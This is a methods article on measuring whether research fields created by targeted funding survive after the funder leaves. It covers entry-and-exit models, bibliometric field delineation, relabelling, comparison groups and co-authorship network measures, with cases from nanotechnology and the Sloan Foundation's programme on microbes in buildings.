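# Measuring whether a research field created by targeted funding survived after the funding ended

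## What it means for a research field to outlive its funding

A research field is a group of researchers who share questions and methods, build on one another's work and recruit successors. Many fields form without a plan, but some, including biomedical engineering, bioethics and nanotechnology in the United States, owe much of their early growth to a foundation or government that paid to increase research on the topic. If the backer later ends or cuts its funding, the field may keep growing, shrink to a small core of researchers, be absorbed into older disciplines or disappear, and it can take a decade to tell which.

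Targeted funding is money that a funder reserves for a topic it has chosen. Under an open call, researchers choose the topic. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, a review of studies on how policy shapes the content of research, date the rise of targeted funding to the middle of the twentieth century, when states began to expect science to help with public problems. Researchers responded by describing their topics as promising and by gathering under "umbrella terms", labels of unclear scope that help to raise money for work nobody can yet describe precisely. Gläser and Laudel have little doubt that targeted funding increases research on the chosen topic, though they found few studies of how it does so. One of these, by Leydesdorff and Gauthier, compared national priority programmes in the Netherlands and Canada. Dutch scientists used the money to expand their specialties in line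 with the chosen priorities. Canadian scientists, who had less unrestricted money to fall back on, used it to continue their existing lines of research, so the programme created no new field that could end when the funding stopped.

Research fields have no agreed boundaries, and Bettencourt and Kaiser, in *General Critical Properties of the Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, call them "difficult to define and compare". *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) studies something narrower, the organised effort to change what a discipline thinks or does. In their account, such a movement lasts only for a finite period and may reach a stable place in institutions, so the end of the campaign for a field does not mean the field has died. As Muehlhauser (2014) summarises their theory in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, a movement is more likely to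 succeed when it has resources such as grants and jobs, and when it has places where its members can stay in contact with potential recruits. Frickel and Gross offered these propositions as a starting point and had not tested them across all movements. Still, a funder that pays for fellowships and centres supplies both the resources and the meeting places, so recruitment is a sensible place to look for damage when the funder leaves.

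### What survives, and in what form

A field has people, questions, organisations and a name, and any of these can outlast the others. *Models of science dynamics* separates people, knowledge and institutions by defining science as a social network of researchers that produces and checks a network of knowledge, with institutions supporting the researchers. We list the name separately because funders attach money to it.

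In bioethics, the questions moved from one group to another. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), a set of histories written for a philanthropic funder, describes how American doctors had long been the presumed authorities on medical ethics but gave the subject little attention. From the 1960s, theologians and philosophers took it over, working under a new name and in new centres, the first of them with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. In nanotechnology, the name outlived the original questions. Eric Drexler and a few others had promoted the field since the 1980s as the building of tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. When the US government set up a national programme, it largely left Drexler out, and most of what is now called nanotechnology is chemistry and materials science.

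The best outcome for a funder is independent growth, in which other sources replace its money and the field keeps growing. Biomedical engineering comes close. Its main private backer, the Whitaker Foundation, closed in 2006. A year earlier, Bloom (2005) reported that the foundation had helped to double the number of academic departments and that other agencies had started funding the field after it did. Much of that account comes from the foundation's own communications director, but degree programmes and tenure-track posts kept increasing after the foundation closed.

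A field may also settle at a smaller size, with fewer people but enough recruits to replace those who leave. Or it may be absorbed, meaning that the research continues inside older disciplines while the separate field and its name fade. Gläser and Laudel cite a study of materials science, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, which found that researchers in all three remained rooted in their home disciplines and so could return to them. Law and economics was only partly absorbed. Conservative foundations, led by the John M. Olin Foundation, spent at least $4.45 million on it between 1985 and 1989, much of it on programmes at elite law schools. Muehlhauser, following a history by Steven Teles, describes it as joining the mainstream of academic law. It was accepted by an older discipline more than fully absorbed into it, because it kept its name.

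Survival in name only is the reverse of absorption. The field's label continues, perhaps along with its journals and centres, while the work becomes something else. Relabelling, which changes what work is called without a matching change in the work, can make this hard to detect. Finally, a field can disappear. Gläser and Laudel report a Dutch study by Laudel and Weyer, who found that where universities have no spare money, state priorities can make other fields disappear without anyone deciding to end them.

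A field's decline is not enough to show that losing a funder harmed it. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) tracked each subject tag's share of preprints on the arXiv repository. Of the 72 fields they analysed, 66 fitted the same curve, with a fairly quick rise and a slower decline. They had selected those 72 from 175 partly because each had a single peak well inside the period, so the result is better evidence of the shape of decline than of how common it is. The repository's total also doubled every six years, so a field that published a constant number of papers would have lost half its share in that time.

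### Ways for funding to end

"The funding ended" can describe several different events. The Whitaker Foundation's governing committee decided in 1991 to close the foundation, fifteen years ahead, and then raised spending to $70 million a year. "It's time to see if the field can fly on its own," its president said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise*. Grantees knew the foundation would close. The Scientist's *Weaned, via Whitaker* reports that 31 biomedical researchers received grants in the year before it shut, and describes one earlier grantee who had used Whitaker money to become competitive for grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. A funder can also close one programme and continue others, as the Hewlett Foundation did when it made its final grants in conflict resolution in 2004.

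A cut gives less warning and may leave part of the money in place. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008) note in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* that research on prions, the misfolded proteins behind "mad cow disease", had become underfunded by the late 1990s and began to slow.

Funding can appear to end when only the funder's name has changed. The Open Philanthropy Project, which published Muehlhauser's case studies, is now called Coefficient Giving. An analyst who searched papers' acknowledgements only for the old name would wrongly conclude that the funding stopped when the name changed. Programmes change names too, and nanotechnology funding both shrank and came under a new name.

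A field may also survive because a new funder steps in. In 2001 the US government barred federal money for work on new lines of human embryonic stem cells. Furman and colleagues, as described by Gläser and Laudel, found in the publication record that research fell until 2003 and recovered between 2004 and 2007, thanks to international collaboration and to elite universities with easy access to other money. The field survived the restriction, but that is weak evidence that it could have survived with no large funder at all.

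### A model of entry and exit

A field is self-sustaining if it can replace the people and money it loses without the funder that built it. Simple arithmetic makes the part about people precise:

next year's researchers = this year's researchers − leavers + entrants

Take a field of 1,000 researchers in which 15% leave each year and 200 people enter, 140 of them paid by the programme. While the programme lasts, the field grows, and it would level off at 1,333, the size at which 15% of the total equals 200. Now the programme stops. Sixty entrants a year remain, and the field shrinks until the leavers also number 60, which happens at 60/0.15 = 400. The distance to 400 closes by 15% a year, so after *t* years the field has

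400 + 600 × 0.85^*t*

researchers. After five years that is about 666. An evaluator who counted heads at that point would find two-thirds of the field still at work, although it was on its way to losing three-fifths. At 400 the field can replace its people, provided that somebody pays for the 60 recruits and the 400 posts. The model is silent on that proviso, and an evaluator has to check it separately.

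The 15% is an assumption. In *Quantifying attrition in science*, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) tracked 142,776 scientists from 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten, or roughly 8% a year in the first five years and under 6% in the next five. *Survivors in science* (2025) reports that 29.4% of women and 33.6% of men were still publishing after 19 years. These figures cover people who left science altogether. A field also loses people who move to another topic, so its own rate should be higher. A programme that has just recruited heavily also leaves behind a young field, and in Kwiek and Szymula's data people leave faster early in their careers. If only 7.5% left each year, the field in the example would settle at 800 and still have about 935 people after five years.

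The model also assumes that people do not leave the field faster once the funding ends, but there is good evidence that they do. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, linked tax records to the staff of laboratories with an R01, the NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory. They compared laboratories whose renewal money came more than 30 days late with similar ones whose money came on time. Where the late grant was the laboratory's only R01, its staff became 3 percentage points more likely not to work in the United States, an increase of about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. The effect was largest for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and there was no effect on faculty employment. All these grants were eventually renewed, so a permanent loss of funding could well have a larger effect. Tham and colleagues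 found no effect in laboratories with several R01s, which suggests that the model's assumption is safest for fields whose members already have other grants.

The table shows how the example changes when people leave the field faster. In one case, the leaving rate doubles to 30% for the first year and then returns to 15%. In another, it rises by 40%, to 21%, and stays there. The 40% figure comes from Tham and colleagues and is only illustrative, because they measured the effect of a temporary gap.

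| Years after the programme stops | 15% leave each year | 30% leave in the first year, then 15% | 21% leave each year | 15% leave, entrants equal 6% of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 910 | 760 | 850 | 910 |
| 2 | 834 | 706 | 732 | 828 |
| 5 | 666 | 588 | 506 | 624 |
| 10 | 518 | 483 | 353 | 389 |
| Eventually | 400 | 400 | 286 | 0 |

The right-hand column drops a different assumption, that 60 people will enter every year however small the field becomes. Recruits often come because of the researchers already there. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) includes a model in which the number of entrants depends on how many papers the field published the year before. Bettencourt and colleagues borrowed equations from the study of epidemics, in which active researchers "infect" newcomers. Their reproductive number is the average number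 of people each researcher brings into the field before leaving it. If the 60 entrants in the example are recruits of this kind, each researcher brings in 0.06 people a year and stays for 1/0.15 years on average, which gives a reproductive number of 0.4. If the number is below one and no recruits come from elsewhere, the field eventually disappears. Bettencourt and colleagues fitted their equations closely to six fields, but they plotted cumulative numbers of authors, which can never fall, so the close fit doesn't test how fields contract.

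Early headcounts can therefore rank fields in the wrong order. After five years, the field heading for zero has 624 people, while the field that lost many at once and will settle at 400 has 588. The difference shows up sooner in the number of entrants. In the fifth year, 41 people enter the first field and 60 enter the second. An evaluator with a few years of data learns more from counting newcomers the old programme did not pay for than from counting everyone.

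### Publication delay and the kinds of indicator

Most evidence about fields comes from papers, which appear long after the grants that funded them. During this publication delay, people take up posts, learn the methods, do the work and see it through review. If the last grants run for three years and papers appear two years after the work, then papers published five years after the last award describe the field as it was when the money ran out, before any of the decline in the table began.

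Ignoring the delay between funding and publication can also lead evaluators to credit funding with effects it didn't have. Gläser and Laudel describe a dispute over a Spanish scheme that tied researchers' salaries to publication in international journals. One team attributed a rise in Spanish articles to the scheme. Critics showed that other causes could explain the rise once they accounted for the delay, and that researchers outside the scheme had increased their output similarly.

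Departures are even harder to date, because an author who seems to have left a field may only be between papers. *TeamTree analysis* dates an author's entry to their first paper in the field and their exit to their last, so its exit counts become less accurate in the most recent years. In the field it examines, most authors published in only one year, usually a single article, so a count of all authors would combine a small lasting workforce with many people who published only briefly.

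Headcounts need other evidence alongside them, and five kinds are common. Co-authorship networks show whether people in the field still work together. Citation communities, which are sets of papers that cite one another much more than chance would predict, show whether they still build on one another's results. The third kind is the journals and conferences where researchers in the field publish and meet, and the fourth is the degree programmes that train new ones. The fifth compares the topics individual researchers work on, and what they call themselves, before and after the grant.

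## Deciding which papers belong to the field and what to compare them with

Most of these indicators start from a list of the field's papers, and the result can depend on how the analyst drew up the list. The rule for deciding which papers or people belong to a field is called its delineation. Zitt, Lelu and colleagues (2019), in *Bibliometric Delineation of Scientific Fields*, explain that there is no ground truth to check such a rule against. In practice, funders, scientists and analysts negotiate the rule, and some of them have a stake in where the boundary falls.

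### Three ways to draw the boundary

An analyst can search titles and abstracts for the words that researchers in the field use. This picks up relevant papers wherever they appear, but writing the search requires knowing the field's vocabulary. Experts can help, though Zitt and colleagues warn that experts tend to favour their own specialty, so a search based on their advice may leave out entire areas.

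A simpler method is to count every paper in the field's dedicated journals, or in the journals that a database files under the field's name. Journal lists change slowly, so years are easy to compare. But they leave out relevant papers in general journals and include irrelevant papers in listed journals.

The third method groups papers into clusters by their citations. An algorithm can link two papers if one cites the other, if both cite the same earlier work, or if a later paper cites both. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) calls these links direct citation, bibliographic coupling and co-citation. In *A new methodology for constructing a publication-level classification system of science*, Waltman and van Eck (2012) used citation links to sort almost ten million papers from 2001–2010 into research areas. The analyst then decides which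 clusters make up the field. A cluster can include papers that never use the field's name, but its boundaries shift as new papers appear, so it is harder to follow over many years.

How an analyst defines the field also limits which questions the list of papers can be used to answer. If the field is defined as a set of papers that cite one another, it will always look like a citation community. If it is defined by its journals, it will seem to disappear when those journals close, even if the researchers publish elsewhere.

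### Precision and recall

A search's precision is the share of its results that belong to the field, and its recall is the share of the field's papers that it finds. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers and a search returns 900, of which 720 belong to the field. The precision is 720/900, or 80%, and the recall is 720/1,000, or 72%. A broader search usually raises recall and lowers precision.

In a study of survival, keeping these percentages stable over time matters more than making them high. If recall is 72% every year, the count is too low but the trend is right. If recall falls from 80% to 60% while the field's output stays at 1,000 papers a year, the count drops from 800 to 600 and the field seems to have shrunk by a quarter.

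Analysts can estimate recall by checking a simple method against a more thorough one. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, searched papers' acknowledgements for words such as "supercomputer". The search found 62–70% of the papers that a language model identified from the full text. The papers it missed were similar in discipline, citations and novelty to the ones it found. An evaluator of a field would want to repeat that check separately for early and late years.

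Precision depends on someone's judgement of which papers belong to the field, and specialists disagree. In *Coping with the delineation of emerging fields*, Muñoz-Écija, Vargas-Quesada and Chinchilla Rodríguez (2018) drew up three lists of nanotechnology journals and asked researchers in the field to judge a sample of 50 papers. The first list was the "Nanoscience & Nanotechnology" category in Web of Science, a large database of publications. The second came from citation clusters, and the third combined the journals that nanotechnology papers cite most with journals that have "nano" in their titles. Precision was 47% for the category, 62% for the clusters and 56% for the combined list. Recall was 34%, 34% and 46% respectively, but true recall is probably lower because the sample could not include papers that all three methods missed.

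With so few papers, the differences between the lists are uncertain. The disagreement among the 98 experts who replied is clearer. Their agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.31 among physicists and 0.09 among biologists, and there was no paper on which all the experts agreed.

### A nine-part search for nanotechnology

*Updating a Search Strategy to Track Emerging Nanotechnologies* (Wang, Porter and colleagues, 2019) combined words and journals in one search of Web of Science for 1991–2017. The search includes any record that matches at least one of its nine parts.

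| Part of the search | Examples of what it finds | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Words beginning with "nano" | nanotube, nanoparticle | 1,505,890 |
| 2. Quantum structures | quantum dot, quantum wire | 176,358 |
| 3. Self-assembly* | self-assembly, self-organisation | 150,199 |
| 4. Microscopy and spectroscopy* | atomic force microscope | 296,829 |
| 5. Nano-related terms | graphene, fullerene | 380,170 |
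| 6. Highly pertinent terms* | quasicrystal, two-dimensional material | 12,656 |
| 7. Moderately pertinent terms* | biosensor, dendrimer | 345,900 |
| 8. Specialised journals | journals with "nano" in the title | 117,346 |
| 9. Journal category | "Nanoscience & Nanotechnology" | 478,680 |
| Any of the nine | | 2,313,133 |

*\* Counts only if the record also contains a word such as "monolayer", "film" or "quantum".*

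The parts overlap, so their counts add up to more than the total. Wang and colleagues then removed duplicates and false matches, such as the chemical formula NaNO2 and the film title "Nanook of the North", which left about 2.2 million records. Searching for "nano*" alone finds about 1.5 million, and the journal category covers only about 22% of the full set.

These percentages are not strictly recall, because some of the extra papers may not be about nanotechnology. Wang and colleagues accept that many observers would call part of their set noise. They also rated the journal category much more favorably than the experts in the earlier survey did, judging well over 95% of records relevant in a small sample from its less central sources.

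The choice between the full search and the journal category can change whether the field appears to have grown faster than the rest of science. From 2007 to 2017, the yearly count rose from 98,427 to 216,459 with the full search, about 8.2% a year, and from 28,346 to 45,906 with the journal category, about 4.9% a year. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) estimates that science grew by 4.1% a year on average over the long run, and both counts grew faster than that. But if science grew by 5% a year over this decade, the field grew faster than science only when measured with the full search.

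Even the 4.9% partly reflects the growth of the list from 27 journals in 2005 to 92 in 2017. Meanwhile, the category's share of the full set fell from 29% to 21%. An evaluator who relied on the category could mistake the spread of nanotechnology into other journals for weakness in the field.

### Updating the search terms

A search query written years ago misses papers that use newer terms, so its recall falls and a healthy field appears to decline. Adding new terms can cause the opposite error if the analyst chooses them because they are becoming more common, since the count will then rise almost regardless of whether the field is growing.

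To update their search, Wang and colleagues ran the old version on papers from 2015–2017 and looked for title phrases that were more common there than in a roughly random sample of 50,000 records. They reduced about 2,260 candidates to 135 and checked each of those by reading a sample of 20 abstracts. They rejected "atomic layer deposition" because only 2 of the 20 abstracts concerned nanotechnology. They accepted "two-dimensional materials", with 14 out of 20, but only when a second word also appeared. They added about 35 terms and variants.

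Wang and colleagues applied the new terms to every year from 1991, so the series has no jump at the date of the update. It may still be biased towards recent years, because the terms came from recent papers and they hoped to find terms whose use had grown quickly. The effect is probably small, because two of the parts gained no terms and in three others the additions raised the count by less than 10%. An evaluator can test for this bias by running the old and new searches over all years, and by looking for early terms that have since gone out of use.

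Another safeguard is to define the field from papers that predate the period under study. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) maps research areas from the references of papers published before 2020 and then analyses papers from 2020–2025. *RAP* (2026) defines its fields from papers first submitted before January 2024. It then uses a language model to classify papers and separates confirmed from uncertain members, so an evaluator could report counts with and without the uncertain ones. A fixed definition prevents apparent growth caused by adding newly fashionable terms to the search. But it will undercount a field that has moved on to new topics, so it is best used alongside an updated search.

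### When the name disappears from the record

Relabelling can distort any count of papers based on the words they use. A field appears to grow when researchers adopt its name for work they were already doing, and to shrink when they drop the name because the funding has ended or the name has become a liability.

In 2025 the NIH edited its award records, instructing staff to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from awards that did not support DEI activities. The software that the NIH uses to sort awards into more than 300 spending categories relies on the same text. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 continuing awards from the 2024 to the 2025 financial year to see how the edits affected the category counts.

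Of 778 continuing projects whose public summaries had not changed, 99.4% stayed in the category for racial and ethnic minority health research. Of 281 whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population, only 15.7% stayed, although all 281 still had funding. Reviewers who did not know which projects had left the category examined a random 50 that had left and found that 42 had met its definition in 2024.

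Xie and colleagues checked whether the names had reflected the work in the first place by using records independent of the summaries, such as clinical trial enrollment. Among new awards with suitable trial data, the share of Black participants was 60 percentage points higher when the award's title named Black populations. The names were therefore quite informative about the work for these awards, but only 2% of new awards had such data.

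It is less clear that the research continued unchanged. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had lost a population's name, and in 49 the edit had also recast the stated aims. Among the random 50, only 9 had records from 2025–2026 showing research that met the definition, and 8 of those reported work done before 2025. Because publication lags behind research, this is weak evidence either way. Two of the three reviewers were also authors of the study. Projects with unchanged summaries may have had a lighter review, so the gap between 99.4% and 15.7% is not a reliable estimate of the edits' effect.

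Relabelling was also only part of the decline. Funding in the category fell by $553.7 million among the awards in the study, and about a fifth of that, $125.0 million, had gone to continuing projects that lost both the name and the category. An evaluator would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to either relabelling or lost research.

The same design works for a field. The evaluator fixes a set of authors, projects or citation clusters before the funding changes, then follows their work, whatever it is called. If their papers continue on the same questions without the old name, the research has survived, though a search for the name would have missed it. If more papers use the name but their topics and references have changed little, at least some of the field's apparent growth is relabelling.

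### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Even with an accurate count, the evaluator can tell what the programme or its closure caused only by comparing the field with similar researchers or topics that didn't receive the targeted funding.

Applicants who narrowly missed a grant are a good comparison group for grantees, since they wanted to do the same work and reviewers rated them almost as highly. If the funder kept no records of them, the evaluator can match each grantee to someone in the same discipline with a similar career length, publication record and grant history. Comparison topics should have publishing habits similar to the funded field's, and should have been similar in size and growth rate before the programme. It also helps if they were at a similar stage of rise or decline. The evaluator should choose the comparison group before looking at the results.

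The topic closest to the field can be a poor comparison. If the programme recruited people from a neighbouring specialty, that specialty shrank because of the programme, and comparing the field with it would exaggerate the programme's effect.

Xie and colleagues compared changes in summaries with those of the previous year. By 2025, 39.7% of the summaries that contained words from a later NIH screening list had lost all of them, compared with 0.08% a year earlier. They also compared populations named or described in the government's 2025 orders and guidance, such as Hispanic and Black Americans, with populations that were not, such as veterans, athletes and twins. In revised summaries, about 48% of sentences naming the first group stayed in place with the name cut out, compared with 0.2% for the second, a gap that ordinary rewriting would not produce.

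Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the funded field over the same period. The table gives invented numbers of papers per year. The dates allow for publication delay, so the middle column covers papers from the last grants.

| | Before the programme | End of the programme | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded field | 200 | 500 | 550 |
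| Comparison topics | 800 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

After the programme ended, the field grew by 10%, which looks like survival. The comparison topics grew by 30%. At their rate the field would have reached 650 papers, so it is 100 short, or about 15%:

(550/500) ÷ (1,300/1,000) = 0.85

The calculation uses ratios because the groups differ in size. Subtracting the raw changes would give 50 − 300 = −250 papers, which mostly reflects the larger size of the comparison group.

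The result is more favourable when measured from before the programme. The comparison topics grew by 62.5% over the whole period, and at that rate the field would have gone from 200 papers to 325. It published 550, or 69% more. At the end of the programme it had been twice its expected size, so it kept part of its lead after the funding ended. An evaluator should report this figure, which concerns the programme as a whole, alongside the earlier figure, which concerns the loss of the funder.

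Both comparisons assume that the field would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the comparison topics. Several years of data from before the programme can show whether the two were growing in parallel, but can't prove that they would have continued to. Funders like to back topics that already look promising, which makes programmes seem more effective than they are. A funder's reason for leaving can bias the second comparison in either direction. If it leaves because the topic is fading, its departure will seem to have caused the decline, but if it leaves because other money has arrived, its departure will seem harmless.

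### Removing the growth of science as a whole

When no suitable comparison topics exist, the minimum is to compare the field with all of science. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the scientific literature grows by 4.1% a year, or 22% over five years. The field in the example would have needed 611 papers to keep its share, so its 550 papers amount to a relative decline of 10%.

The 4.1% growth rate is an average over centuries, and Bornmann and colleagues found that growth was faster in some periods than in others. Databases also add journals, which raises the counts for both the field and science as a whole without any new research. An evaluator should therefore calculate the growth of science from the same database and years as the field's count.

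Cleaning the data changes the baseline too. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) removes articles in journals with suspect practices before it counts. According to the National Science Board's *Technical Appendix* (2025), this has removed 5% to 9% of Scopus articles each year since 2014, compared with 3% or less before 2010. In materials science, which overlaps heavily with nanotechnology, NCSES's *Technical Appendix* reports that share as 21%. Comparing an uncleaned count of nanotechnology papers with a cleaned count for all of science would make the field seem to be doing better than it was.

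## Whether researchers keep writing papers together

A list of a field's papers also shows who worked with whom. An analyst can turn it into a co-authorship network by drawing a point for each author and a link between any two authors who have written a paper together. A paper with four authors creates six links, one for each pair. If a programme brings people together, links should appear while its grants run. To judge whether the field survived, the analyst checks whether people kept forming and renewing links after the grants ended. Joint papers are only a partial record of collaboration, but they are public and dated, and they exist for the years before a programme as well as after it.

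Analysts use a few standard measures to describe such a network:

- A component is a set of authors who can all reach one another through chains of joint papers. The giant component is the largest of these, and its size is usually given as a share of all authors.
- Density is the share of all possible links that exist. A network of *N* authors has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible links.
- Transitivity is the chance that two co-authors of the same person have also written together.
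- Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two authors. Analysts report its average, or its largest value, which they call the diameter.

A small example shows how differently these measures can behave. Eight authors form two groups of four, and everyone has written with everyone else in their group, which makes six links per group. A grant then pays for one paper by two authors, one from each group, which adds a thirteenth link. Eight authors have 28 possible links, so the density is 13/28, or 0.46. There are 30 cases of one author with two co-authors, and in 24 of them the two co-authors have also written together, so the transitivity is 24/30, or 0.80. The table shows what happens when the analyst removes the funded paper.

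| | With the funded paper | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 1 | 2 |
| Giant component | 100% of authors | 50% of authors |
| Density | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Transitivity | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Average path length in the giant component | 1.86 | 1.00 |

The community has split in half, but only the first two rows make this obvious. Density hardly changes, because it counts links regardless of where they are. Transitivity rises and path length falls, which analysts usually read as signs of a closer community.

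### The size at which a field joins up

Much of the interest in giant components comes from a theory of how fields form. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, start from the observation that the number of links, *E*, grows as a power of the number of authors, *N*:

*E* = *cN*^*α*^

*c* and *α* are constants that differ between fields. The average author has 2*E*/*N* co-authors, which equals 2*cN*^*α*−1^, so this average rises as the field grows if *α* is above 1. With an *α* of 1.36, doubling the number of authors gives each of them about 28% more co-authors on average. Once the average passes a critical level, the separate clusters join into a giant component that grows to include nearly everyone. The critical level ranged from 1.65 to 4.01 co-authors per author in the nine fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser studied.

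| Field | Authors in the data | *α* | Authors when the giant component formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 |
| H5N1 influenza | 66,629 | 1.05 | 18 |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | 915 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | 61 |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 4,190 | 1.17 | 157 |
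| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | 228 |

The theory borrows from the physics of phase transitions. Water and carbon dioxide boil at different temperatures, but the same equations describe both near the boiling point. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that research fields likewise join up at different sizes but in the same way. In their best fit, the share of authors in the largest component grows roughly as the square root of the distance above the critical level. They call the evidence suggestive because the data near the transition were limited and noisy for most fields.

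Their contrasting case is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur near room temperature. An earlier report, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), included it among eight fields, but it is not among the nine here. Despite 871 publications by 1,637 authors, its *α* was 0.99 and no giant component formed. People kept joining the field, but they worked in small separate groups. This fits the theory, though it is a single example. The lists of papers also changed considerably between the two studies. For carbon nanotubes, the earlier list had 25,464 authors up to 2005 and the later list had 4,190 up to 2011, but *α* was 1.17 in both.

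*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) tested the idea on more topics, without relying on experts to choose the papers. Citron and Way used a program to sort 189,000 condensed matter physics preprints into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, scattered groups joined first into a branching, tree-like component and then into a dense one. In 17, the largest component was still tree-like, and 9 showed little or no sign of a giant component. Papers drawn at random from the same collection behaved very differently, so the pattern isn't just a result of accumulating enough papers.

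Some of the exceptions came from missing papers. When Citron and Way repeated the analysis with 660,000 articles from Web of Science, ten mostly experimental topics that had looked fragmented formed large giant components. An evaluator whose search misses more papers in later years could therefore wrongly conclude that a field has broken apart. Citron and Way also point out that a well-established field may lack a giant component because its research groups seldom work together.

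A giant component is weak evidence of survival for other reasons too. It forms early, and in nanotechnology it appeared when the field had less than 0.5% of the authors it would have by 2010. It also isn't unique to fields. Bettencourt and Kaiser note similar transitions in the whole arXiv repository and the full set of US patents, and they conclude that the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

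Density is even easier to misread, because it falls as a successful field grows and may rise when a field loses its outer members. Possible links grow roughly with the square of the number of authors, and actual links grow more slowly. In a field with an *α* of 1.36, density falls by about 36% each time the number of authors doubles, even as the average author gains co-authors.

The theory does give a reason to worry about what happens when funding ends. Bettencourt and Kaiser found that near the transition, the network resembles a chain of tight groups with only a few links from each group to the next. Losing one of those links can split the chain, as in the example with eight authors. But they did not observe any field's network splitting, and their method could not have detected it, because it never removes a link once it is added.

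### The Sloan Foundation's programme on microbes in buildings

In 2004 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, began supporting research on microbes in homes, vehicles and water systems. It hoped to combine microbiology and building science into a new field, the "microbiology of the built environment". Over 15 years the programme spent more than $50 million, in grants of $3,500 to $2.5 million. The Sloan Foundation's *Microbiology of the Built Environment* lists among the programme's goals a research community "that will endure beyond the program's timeline".

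Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding*, examined whether the programme had produced a community at all. They searched for papers that acknowledged the funding, asked grantees to correct the list, and ended up with 307 they could analyse. They defined the funded community as the 438 people who had written at least two of these papers, or who had written one and also published heavily in the same journals. For comparison, they took the most prolific other authors in those journals and dropped 72 who had no co-author in the data, which left 698.

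Hicks and colleagues then collected up to 200 papers by each author since 1999, on any subject and with any funding, and built a separate network for each group.

| | Funded authors | Comparison authors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Fewer than 5 by the end | 15–20 |
| Giant component | Close to 100% | Close to 100% |
| Density | About 10% from 2012 | Below about 2.5% throughout |
| Transitivity | Peak near 90% in 2012, then somewhat lower | About 50% by 2018 |
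| Diameter | Lower than the comparison group's from about 2010, and falling | Above 10 |

The differences mostly held when Hicks and colleagues rewired 5% of the links at random to simulate errors in the data, and when they kept only authors with at least 50 papers. They conclude that the funded researchers came together as a community.

That is probably right, but the contrast is smaller than it looks from the numbers. The extra components in the comparison group were mostly isolated people, some of whom didn't belong there, such as writers of news stories for the journals. Hicks and colleagues also treat density as independent of a network's size, which it is not. At 10% density in a network of 400, an author has about 40 co-authors. At 2.5% in a network of 698, an author has about 17. The funded authors therefore had a little over twice as many co-authors each, although their network was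 four times as dense.

They also interpret high transitivity as a sign that a network has no separate clusters, but in the example above, transitivity is highest when the two groups have no connection. Papers with long author lists also complicate the measurement. A single paper by 100 members of a 400-author network links every pair of them, which creates 4,950 links, or about 6% of all possible links. Neither of the two checks removes such papers.

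There are also two reasons to doubt how much of the difference the programme caused. First, Hicks and colleagues chose funded authors for having written papers in the programme, often with each other, but chose comparison authors for publishing a lot in certain journals. Some of the difference in connection therefore comes from how they were selected. Second, allowing two to three years for publication, they date the consolidation to 2008–2010, but the number of new research awards grew rapidly only from 2011. Perhaps the small early grants were enough, or perhaps Sloan found researchers who were already coming together. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't establish that microbiologists were writing with building scientists, because an attempt to classify authors by how they described their own work failed.

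The study was not designed to measure whether the field survived, and it provides almost no evidence about it. Its networks are cumulative, so each year's network contains every link since 1999. If all the funded authors had stopped working together in 2015, their links would still have been in the 2018 network. Hicks and colleagues chose this method partly because the data for 2018 were incomplete and the programme was winding down. They also drew the network for separate periods, and in 2015–2018 nearly all the funded authors were in one or two large clusters. But they warn against reading too much into drawings, and those were peak years for the programme. The number of active research awards had been highest in 2014, and the number of funded papers was highest in 2016.

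There seems to be no later network analysis of this community, only indirect evidence. Sloan paid for a meeting in November 2019, and its agenda, the Banbury Center's *Microbiology of the Built Environment* (2019), includes the "challenges of long-term momentum for the field". *Viruses in the Built Environment (VIBE) meeting report*, by researchers who study indoor viruses, credits Sloan with laying the foundation for work across disciplines and calls for new funding to continue it.

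Researchers in the field still meet. The Sloan Foundation's *Gordon Research Conferences* records a grant towards the first conference in a specialist series, which was held in 2018. Gordon Research Conferences lists further meetings in 2022 and 2025, and added a seminar for early-career researchers to the series in 2025. All three conference chairs had taken part in the 2019 meeting, so the series has continued under people from the years of Sloan funding.

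Other funders support some of the research. *The Indoor Microbiome* (2026), a review of 106 studies of microbes in homes, schools and other buildings, received public funding from the European Union, Switzerland, Britain and Australia. This funding doesn't show that the people Sloan brought together still write papers together.

### Letting links expire

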